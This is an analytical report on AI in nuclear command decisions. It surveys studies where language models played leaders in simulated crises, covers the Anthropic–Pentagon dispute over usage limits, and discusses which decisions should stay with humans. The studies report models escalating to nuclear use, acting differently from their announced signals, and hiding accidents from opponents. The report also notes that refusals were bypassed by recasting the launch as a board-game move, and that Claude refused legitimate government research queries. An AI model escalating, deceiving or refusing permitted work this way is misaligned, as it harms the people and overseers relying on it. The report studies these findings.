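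Giving leaders more time would help prevent a mistaken launch, whatever had caused the alarm. Podvig considers the Soviet decision not to rely on launching before enemy missiles landed perhaps the most important protection against a mistaken war. A leader who waits for a nuclear explosion has evidence that a faulty chip cannot produce, but by then many of the country's weapons may have been destroyed. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States, which Soviet planners apparently considered enough.

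Russia may have become more willing to launch before an attack lands. Since 2020, its nuclear doctrine has allowed nuclear use after reliable data that missiles have been launched against it, and a 2024 revision added massive attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the actual procedures may not have changed, but that a move to launching on warning would certainly make false alarms more dangerous. Keeping fewer missiles on high alert might not help. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) argued that a cut to about 500 high-alert warheads on each side would leave Russian forces just as vulnerable to a first strike, and so would not reduce the risk. Lin argues that giving up silo-based missiles would remove the United States' need to launch them before they were destroyed.

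Governments could also exclude AI from some functions altogether, and Lin's criteria for lower-risk uses are a good place to start. He favours uses where little is at stake, companies already use similar tools, and people have time to review the output and a clear way to tell whether it is right. Engineers should also be able to isolate the system if it fails and limit the damage. Software that predicts when a truck needs a new part meets most of these conditions, but software used to advise a president on whether an attack is under way meets almost none.

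Excluding AI also gives up its benefits. Peters argues that if AI can predict an adversary's behaviour better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. Exclusion also can't keep AI out of the intelligence reports that leaders read in the weeks before a crisis, so Shanahan's disclosure rule would still be needed. A government could compromise by using AI in some warning channels while keeping at least one free of machine learning from the sensor to the officer. If the channels gave conflicting results, the officer would at least know that something was wrong.

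## What do language models choose in simulated nuclear crises?

Researchers have begun testing language models by having them play a leader or adviser in a simulated nuclear crisis. What the models tend to recommend matters because they may help write the assessments that leaders read, though the researchers don't propose letting a model decide on a real launch.

So far, language models' choices in simulated nuclear crises have depended heavily on the test. Three studies published in 2026 included OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In one, it launched a nuclear attack in almost every run. In another, it almost never chose to use a nuclear weapon, and in the third, it mostly held back unless the game had a deadline.

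*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five older models in a wargame. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as nuclear use. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

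### Twenty-one games between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had better technology and more nuclear weapons, while the other had a much bigger army. They roughly resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

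Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a signal announcing its intended action and an actual action, which could differ. Both players moved at the same time. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender through diplomatic protest and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave every option a number, such as 450 for a tactical nuclear strike on a military target and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions. Whoever chose the more aggressive option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a player who got far enough ahead won immediately.

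Payne could measure how often the models did what they had announced because the simulation separated signals from actions. GPT-5.2 and Claude did so about three-quarters of the time and Gemini half the time. At low levels of escalation, 84% of Claude's actions matched its signals, but once it reached the nuclear options, it usually went further than it had announced.

The game also included accidents. When a model chose any nuclear option, even a signal, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with an option one to three steps higher. Only that model learned that the change was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider telling their opponents about the accidents, but none did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression.

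Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Eight of the 30 options involved some concession, the mildest being a symbolic gesture of restraint, but no model ever chose one. The most accommodating action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened in about 7% of moves.

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run for up to 40. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. In one of those wins, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

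The deadlines may not fully explain this change, because the scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening. In one, the opponent might launch within hours, and the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". None of the open-ended scenarios was that extreme, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

### What the 95% counts

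Reports of the study differ on what its best-known figure, 95%, measures. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), a summary from Payne's own university, King's College London, applies the figure to signalling in its headline but later quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

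In all 21 games in Payne's paper, at least one player made a nuclear signal, and in 20 of them (95%) both players did. A signal could be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. At least one player reached level 450 or higher in 20 games (95%). The exception was GPT-5.2's match against itself, which lasted 40 turns and never went beyond signalling.

Payne calls everything from 450 upwards tactical nuclear use, but two options in that range are only threats. One targets the enemy's cities and demands surrender, and the other is a final warning before a strategic strike. Claude once wrote that it preferred the threat against cities because this stayed "below actual nuclear use". A game could count towards the 95% without anyone firing a nuclear weapon. Payne notes three cases in which players made such threats before any nuclear use, although someone may have used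 a weapon later in those games. The 95% may also include games in which an accident pushed a move to 450 or above. Models therefore used nuclear weapons in at most twenty games, and may have deliberately chosen to in fewer.

It is also a count of games, and most moves in those games were much milder. Payne lists 28 moves at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both players had also made such a move on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of 658 moves, or about 11%.

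Three games reached all-out nuclear war. In one, Gemini chose it deliberately by the fourth turn of a scenario whose premise was that whoever struck first would survive. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but an accident escalated it to all-out war. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that both games ended immediately, so neither player could react to the mistake.

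The models seldom backed down after an opponent's nuclear move. They de-escalated 25% of the time in response to all kinds of nuclear moves, including signals, though Axios also wrote that this figure described only responses to the use of nuclear weapons. For moves at 450 or above, Payne gives 18% in the main text and 14% in an appendix.

### What the rules rewarded

A model had little to gain from conceding in this game. Whoever chose the more aggressive option gained territory, so a player who conceded lost territory unless the opponent conceded at least as much. The two sides couldn't negotiate a settlement that left both better off. Nuclear strikes wore down both armies, but civilian deaths didn't affect the score.

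The game counted all-out nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both players chose it in the same turn. A player who chose it alone gained territory, and if that was enough to win, the game ended before the other side could retaliate. But both countries had missiles on submarines, and in a real war those submarines could have fired back the next day.

Much of the deadline effect may arise because the game ends before a player can suffer the consequences of a nuclear strike on the last turn. A leader facing a real deadline would still have to live with those consequences.

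Some of the prompts also encouraged escalation. In a scenario about regime survival, the prompt said that "the nuclear taboo exists for good reason" but that the model had to consider every option when the alternative was national annihilation. A model that used nuclear weapons in this scenario was therefore following a suggestion in its prompt.

### Single questions without a winner

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) took a simpler approach, using 151 scenarios written by two experts in international relations. Of these, 76 were about escalation and the rest were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and whether the prompt contained extra sentences about the danger. They asked each of eight models every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

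The model chose one of five escalation options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. In one scenario, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected a nuclear first strike as disproportionate and recommended threatening one instead.

The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of their answers. Almost all of these choices were threats. No model chose nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it in 29,580 attempts.

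The answers often changed when the researchers asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear options more often for some countries than others, averaging 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference isn't necessarily a mistake, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a sample that the researchers reviewed, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

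A model's caution about escalation didn't carry over to other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in the simulated crises, but it refused to cooperate with arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven. All eight models almost always advised countries without nuclear weapons not to build them.

### Asking in Japanese

A third study found that the language of the prompt could matter as much as anything in the scenario. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to choose the final move in a contest over an invented resource. Each model advised a country with armed nuclear weapons. Its opponent had none, so a launch guaranteed victory without risk of retaliation. The prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win and did not mention civilians or morality.

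When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When its side was far ahead and had no need to launch, it launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. But when it was losing badly, it launched in 97% of runs in English and 90% in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese than in English when it was ahead (13% compared with 53%), but it launched every time in French and Portuguese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

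Claude Opus 4.6 had translated the prompts, so the translation's wording might have caused the difference. To test this, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the English prompt and told it which language to reason in. Its launch rate was 37% when it reasoned in Japanese and 93% when it reasoned in English, so the language of reasoning made a difference even with the same scenario wording.

The models' Japanese output referred to moral harm and millions of deaths, neither of which was in the prompt. Touchent suggests that the models learned these associations from Japanese writing about nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but Hiroshima appears in almost none of the recorded reasoning, and nobody outside the companies can check the training data.

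### One model, three results

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so differences between models can't explain why the results are so far apart.

| Study | Task | What nuclear use brings | GPT-5.2's choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payne | Lead a country against another model for up to 40 turns | Usually territory, sometimes immediate victory | Level 450 or above in 17% of open-ended games and all games with deadlines |
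| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options, once | Nothing, since the test ends with the answer | Nuclear threat in 15% of answers, nuclear use in under 0.01% |
| Touchent | Choose the last move after an order to win | Certain victory without retaliation | Launch in 93% to 100% of runs |

Part of the gap between the first two studies comes from how they count nuclear use. Payne counted a game if either player reached the threshold at least once, and an average game had about 31 moves. If a model chose nuclear use 1.9% of the time, the highest rate in the benchmark, and each move were independent, about 45% of games of that length would include at least one nuclear strike.

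That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 hardly ever chose nuclear use in the benchmark. The alarming language in Payne's scenarios probably isn't enough either. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that a country's survival was at stake and that some advisers wanted a strategic nuclear strike, GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use rose by only about four percentage points. The contest itself is the more likely cause. Unlike the benchmark, Payne's games gave the model an opponent to beat, and that opponent kept escalating. The scoring also penalized restraint, and the model had information showing that it was losing.

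### Do the models lack a nuclear taboo?

Payne concluded that the nuclear taboo did not stop his models from escalating. Their outputs described tactical nuclear weapons as ordinary tools of pressure and became much more cautious only near all-out war. Payne suggests the models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026), thinks models may not understand the stakes as people do.

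A simpler explanation is that the models were playing a game. Someone who launches missiles in a computer game may be horrified by real ones. Touchent's experience supports this explanation. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the choice as a move in a board game, and then they all took part. GPT-5.2 wrote in one answer that the rules set no penalty for launching.

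But models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules don't explain everything. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was level or ahead, although a launch would have broken the tie and guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 launched every time in both situations. Claude Opus seems to have been somewhat reluctant to launch even when ordered to win, at least until it was losing, when it launched in 90% of runs.

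It's hard to say whether people would do better, because none of the three studies gave its scenarios to human players. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with experts, but their game had no nuclear options. People's answers also depend on the choices they are offered, as Sagan and Valentino found when they added a diplomatic settlement to their Iran survey. Payne's models might also have looked less aggressive if the game had offered a compromise worth taking.

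It isn't fair to compare the models with real leaders either. Leaders have used no nuclear weapons since 1945, but they knew that the victims would be real. Payne suggests that the human taboo on using nuclear weapons may never have faced enough pressure to break, but a game between language models is poor evidence for that.

These were games, but that is only limited reassurance. A military that used a model in a crisis would give it a goal, a list of options and a description of the enemy, probably with a deadline and a warning that the country's survival was at stake. That prompt would read much like one of Payne's scenarios. If models are restrained when asked a direct question but aggressive when they have an opponent to beat, their behavior against an opponent may be the better guide to how they would act in a war. The studies can't settle this, because no one can check their results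 against a real nuclear crisis.

Developers have since released stronger models than any of these, and the results may not apply to them. Even within one family, the tests differ too much to show whether the models became more or less cautious. Claude Sonnet 4 reached level 450 in most of its games, Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in the benchmark, and Sonnet 4.6 launched in most English runs when neither side was ahead. A government considering a newer model would need to test it in several ways, because good results in one kind of test are weak evidence of how it would do in others.

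### Does inconsistency rule out delegation?

Engineers could remove much of the randomness in a model's answers, so inconsistency is a weaker reason than it may first appear for not letting a model decide on a nuclear launch. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows some random variation. A developer could lower that setting, or ask the same question many times and take the majority answer. If a model had a 20% chance of recommending a nuclear threat each time, the majority of five independent runs would recommend one only about 6% of the time.

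Taking the majority of several answers makes a model more consistent but doesn't improve its judgment. If a model had an 80% chance of giving a disastrous answer, the majority of five answers would be disastrous 94% of the time. In the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often. The computer in Kahn's Doomsday Machine frightened people because it would have been perfectly consistent.

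Sensitivity to details that shouldn't matter is a more serious problem, and repeating the same question won't reveal it. Someone who ran Touchent's test a thousand times in English would not discover that Claude behaved differently in Japanese. Even telling Claude to reason in English, when the prompt was already in English, raised its launch rate from 40% to 93% when it was far ahead. No tester could try every wording that a real crisis might produce, so good test results would give little assurance about how a model would behave in one.

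Instability alone is therefore a good reason not to delegate the launch decision to these models, but it doesn't rule out delegation forever, because a future model might give the same answer in every language and under every deadline. Its supporters would still have to show that the answer was right, and people who object on principle to machines making this decision would still object.

For models that only advise, the problem is more immediate. An official who asks a question once sees a single confident recommendation and cannot tell that another run might have advised the opposite. Since people tend to trust computer output too much, the official may not think to ask again. A ministry could reduce this risk by running each question many times, in several wordings and languages, and showing officials how much the answers varied, for example that the model recommended a nuclear threat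 in two runs out of five.

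## Who may set limits on military AI: governments or developers?

Companies that build language models set rules for how customers, now including armed forces, may use them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, responded in early 2026 by declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

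The two sides disagreed about whether a company may keep any say over how the military uses its product. Their dispute became linked with nuclear war because of a hypothetical question about a missile attack on the United States, but neither side proposed letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

### Two limits and "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits once a model was running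 on the military's systems, because it could not see how people used the model, alter it or switch it off.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that nobody had written surveillance law with AI in mind. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would now have been a departure from general policy.

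### The missile question

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, asked Amodei whether Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons would make it refuse to let Claude help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December and cites people familiar with the administration, who said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

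A defence official gave a similar account in *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. In this version, the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile, the meeting took place in January, and Amodei's answer amounted to "You could call us and we'd work it out."

Anthropic called the story "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that every draft contract the company proposed would have let the military use Claude for missile defence.

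Michael repeated his account in a court declaration, dating the meeting to 4 December. He said Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call in real time and ask for an exception. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but that finding doesn't establish what Amodei said at the meeting. Amodei may have offered to handle unforeseen cases by phone while the company's drafts already allowed missile defence. Anthropic denies that he made such an offer.

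The drafts matter more than the conversation because only a signed text would have bound anyone. If the spokesman described them accurately, the Pentagon could have gotten its answer in writing. The military also didn't need Anthropic's help to run a model it had already installed, so it could have used Claude against the missiles and argued about the contract the next day, unless Claude itself had refused.

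Michael had asked about shooting missiles down, not launching them, and missile defence raises its own questions about automation. A senior defence official told the Post that a human would stay in the loop for every decision on using nuclear weapons, and that the department was not considering handing the decision to AI. Anthropic did not ask for a separate rule on nuclear launch and had little need for one, since a launch that no human had decided on would be lethal autonomous warfare on any ordinary reading of the term.

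### From an ultimatum to two court rulings

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon got worse after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir, the contractor that supplied Claude to the military, what part the model had played in the operation. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing concern, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

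On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept all lawful uses of it. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are inconsistent, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

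Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found no reason to think that Anthropic would. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

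The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The second law, under which that designation was made, covers manipulation of a product by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that he called this a "certainty", not merely a risk. The majority accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law required malice too, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

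The majority said its decision did not conflict with the California ruling because the two laws differ. However, the courts do seem to disagree about the government's motive. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. The D.C. majority found that the designation followed from the company's refusal of a contract term and not from its advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority's reading of "manipulate" is also very broad. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to many other AI suppliers.

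In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but the rest of the government can still use Anthropic's products.

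Michael was still critical of Anthropic on 20 November, when he told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). He complained that Anthropic forbids weapons development, although RedState, a conservative site, reports that the company had allowed it.

### What OpenAI and others accepted

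OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Trump blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three things the company will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract permits "all lawful purposes", and its limits are narrower than that list. It stops the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the limit depends on existing rules, including the Pentagon's own. The contract restricts other high-stakes decisions in a similar way.

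Pentagon policy requires a human for nuclear launch, so today the clause would keep OpenAI's models from making the launch decision. If a president dropped the policy, the contract might no longer prevent this. OpenAI says it still would, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist now. But in the published passage on weapons, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons carries a date, so a government lawyer could dispute OpenAI's reading.

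OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. It runs the models in the cloud instead of installing them on devices such as drones, operates its own filters, and has staff with security clearances "in the loop". Running models only in the cloud might well keep them out of drones, but it would do less to keep them out of nuclear launch decisions, because a command centre could use a model over a network. In a leaked memo that the California court describes, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater".

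OpenAI says it has more power to interfere with its models in use than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon accepted this while calling Anthropic a risk, which suggests that it cared more about who had the final word in the contract than about who had technical access.

OpenAI told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation, and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems.

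In July OpenAI published broader principles, which also apply to its existing Pentagon work. The company will not support systems that choose and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization". It can be enough for people to make informed decisions beforehand about the type of target, area, duration and other constraints, without approving every action. OpenAI also rejects automated decisions that directly affect an identifiable person's rights, liberty or safety, such as a finding that someone meets the legal standard for arrest.

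OpenAI's principles don't mention nuclear weapons. Someone could argue that a leader who switches on an automatic retaliation system has made the kind of advance decision the principles allow. OpenAI could answer that it also promises to consider whether a system allows real human judgment "during the act of decision-making", which automatic retaliation would not. The second reading seems closer to the document's purpose, but a nuclear rule shouldn't depend on which passage a reader finds more important.

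### Does the government have the better claim?

Hegseth mainly argued that voters choose a president to command the armed forces, and nobody elected technology executives. Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote in February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The argument is convincing against a company that wants to approve operations one by one, because its managers would then decide which missions go ahead. It is much weaker against a fixed condition that both sides read before signing, because a supplier that won't sell for a certain purpose isn't commanding anybody, and the government can buy elsewhere.

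The Pentagon also says that the law already prevents abuse. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). But no American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main restriction specific to them is the Pentagon's own directive, which the department can rewrite, though Congress requires it to report the changes. The department therefore decides for itself much of what "all lawful uses" includes.

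The Pentagon has a reason to reject Anthropic's limits even if it doesn't want to do either of the things they forbid. An official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," presumably meaning that commanders can't stop mid-operation to work out whether a supplier's rule applies. That is a fair objection to a vague rule, and "autonomous" is a vague word, but the objection supports a clearer rule as much as no rule at all.

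The government's best argument is about reliability in an emergency. Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit relied partly on a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, a model trained to refuse some requests may also refuse a legitimate one that resembles them, and nobody could retrain it in the ten minutes before a missile lands. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, but Touchent's experiments with different languages suggest that testers can't anticipate everything that changes a model's answer.

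The same uncertainty applies to models whose makers set no limits, since they can also fail or misinterpret instructions. A model that never refused would carry out mistaken orders too. If an army can't intercept a missile because one company's software refuses, it needs a second way to intercept missiles, whatever the contract permits.

### Do developers?

Amodei told Michael that his proposals came from understanding how Anthropic's models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Developers know a lot about this that their customers don't, so their warning that a model is not ready to kill without supervision deserves to be taken seriously. But Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and officers know more about the conditions in which they would use a weapon. The argument from expertise would also no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. It hardly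 applies to mass surveillance, which might be more dangerous if the AI were good at it. A limit on surveillance depends mostly on a political judgement about privacy, on which engineers have no special authority.

Developers have a stronger case when they claim a right to refuse. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch to another. The lawsuits are about whether the government may also punish a company for refusing, by excluding it from other contractors' military work.

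However, a right to refuse gives a company little power over what the military does. In February, Claude was one of the few models available on classified networks, so Anthropic had some leverage. Three months later, eight other companies were willing to supply models for those networks. Unless all capable developers refuse the same use, one company's limit mostly affects which company gets the contract.

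Developers can also argue that the law has fallen behind, and the OpenAI agreement offers some evidence. Within days of signing it, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a sentence forbidding deliberate surveillance of Americans with personal data bought from companies. They would have had less reason to add it if "lawful" had clearly excluded the practice. But a gap in the law is a reason for Congress to legislate, and company rules are a poor substitute because companies can change them at will. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons a year later. Albergotti cites a complaint by the legal site Lawfare that a defence secretary and a start-up's chief executive were settling such terms by "bilateral haggling" when Congress should have set them.

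### What Congress has done about nuclear launch

Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 contains the principle that a launch order needs "positive human actions". The section is law, but it states a policy and attaches no penalty or funding ban. A later Congress could repeal it with an ordinary act. A president might depart from it even without a repeal, since it would be hard to find anyone who could enforce it in court.

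In April 2023, Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House, including one Republican, proposed a bill stricter than section 1638. It would have banned federal spending on any autonomous weapons system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". The ban also covered choosing targets for a launch, an earlier step than section 1638 covers. A spending ban has more force than a statement of policy because officials who break it risk penalties. The bill would not have limited the president's own authority to order a launch. It expired with that Congress in January 2025.

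In March 2026, after the break with Anthropic, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons and would write versions of Anthropic's two limits into law. If Congress passed it, the limits would no longer depend on a supplier's terms. OpenAI also says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, though Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks which uses OpenAI means.

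The table compares the American rules that bear on an AI launch decision.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who could undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon policy of a human in the loop | The armed forces | The president, without Congress |
| Section 1638 | The government, but with no penalty | Congress by a new law; a president could also disregard it |
| 2023 bill | Nobody, since it never passed; it would have bound anyone spending federal money | Had it passed, Congress by a new law |
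| OpenAI's contract | OpenAI and the Pentagon | The two together, or either by ending the contract |
| OpenAI's principles | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's two limits | Customers who accept its terms | Anthropic |

A later Congress can repeal any statute, but only with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so even a weak law is harder to undo than a policy or a company's terms. A president could claim that a strict ban interferes with his powers as commander-in-chief, but that claim would be harder to make against a law that only required him to make the decision himself.

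Company rules also can't cover every way of automating a launch. A government could build its own version of Perimeter without a language model or the consent of any company that makes one.

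## Which other decisions should stay with humans?

Software already makes decisions that many lives depend on. It shuts down nuclear reactors, fires at missiles approaching a warship and brakes cars before they hit someone, and few people want a human to approve each of these actions. Many of the same people would object to software that sentenced a defendant or picked out a person to kill. A rule that reserved every life-and-death decision for humans would forbid the reactor controls as well as the automated judge, so its supporters need a way to tell these decisions apart.

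### Six tests

Researchers have proposed tests for several purposes. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, looks for tasks that people do entirely on computers but that still resist automation. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list the features of a task that should affect how freely a person or an AI agent hands it to another. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, want to identify decisions that a government may never delegate. Their tests overlap, and together with the arguments about nuclear launch they come down to six questions:

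1. Can anyone undo the decision?
2. How much harm could a mistake do?
3. Do people find out afterwards whether the decision was right, so that they can improve the system?
4. Do people disagree about what a right decision would be?
5. Does the decision need someone with public authority who can answer for it?
6. Is there time for a human to decide?

Irreversibility alone can't determine which decisions should stay with humans. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on sending an email than on drafting one, because nobody can take back a sent email. Li's example of a purely irreversible act is a keystroke that executes a $500 million trade. But trading programs make irreversible trades all day, and most people accept this.

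Mistakes that each do little harm may also do great harm in total, so judging a system by a typical mistake can miss most of the damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts by crudely averaging people's incomes, then sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment. Engin and colleagues recount that officials gradually removed human review and that hundreds of thousands of the debts later turned out to be unlawful. It took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

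Feedback lets people trust a system they don't understand. Anyone can check a formal proof with a program, so it hardly matters who or what wrote it. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. A leader who launches nuclear weapons in response to a warning may never find out whether waiting would have been better.

To explain conflicts of values, Li borrows the organisational theorist Karl Weick's distinction between people who are uncertain because they lack information and people who have the same information but disagree about what it means. AI can help a lot when information is missing. Li describes a 72-year-old with advanced lung cancer whose family disagrees about whether to treat it aggressively. A better forecast of survival would help them, but it would not settle how much suffering a few more months are worth. Li concludes that AI "cannot" plan this treatment,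 which seems too strong, since a language model can discuss all of this and suggest a plan. However good the suggestion is, though, the choice belongs to the patient.

The question about authority extends the argument from legitimacy against automated launch to other decisions. Engin and colleagues distinguish between a system whose records people can inspect and a person whom others can punish, remove or overrule, so improving a system's records does not meet the need for such a person.

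Time differs from the other tests because a shortage of it is a reason to use a machine. A shortage can also be a reason to change the situation so that people have more time to decide.

### What is it worth to wait?

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why irreversible decisions call for extra caution, even from someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Their example was development that permanently destroys a natural area.

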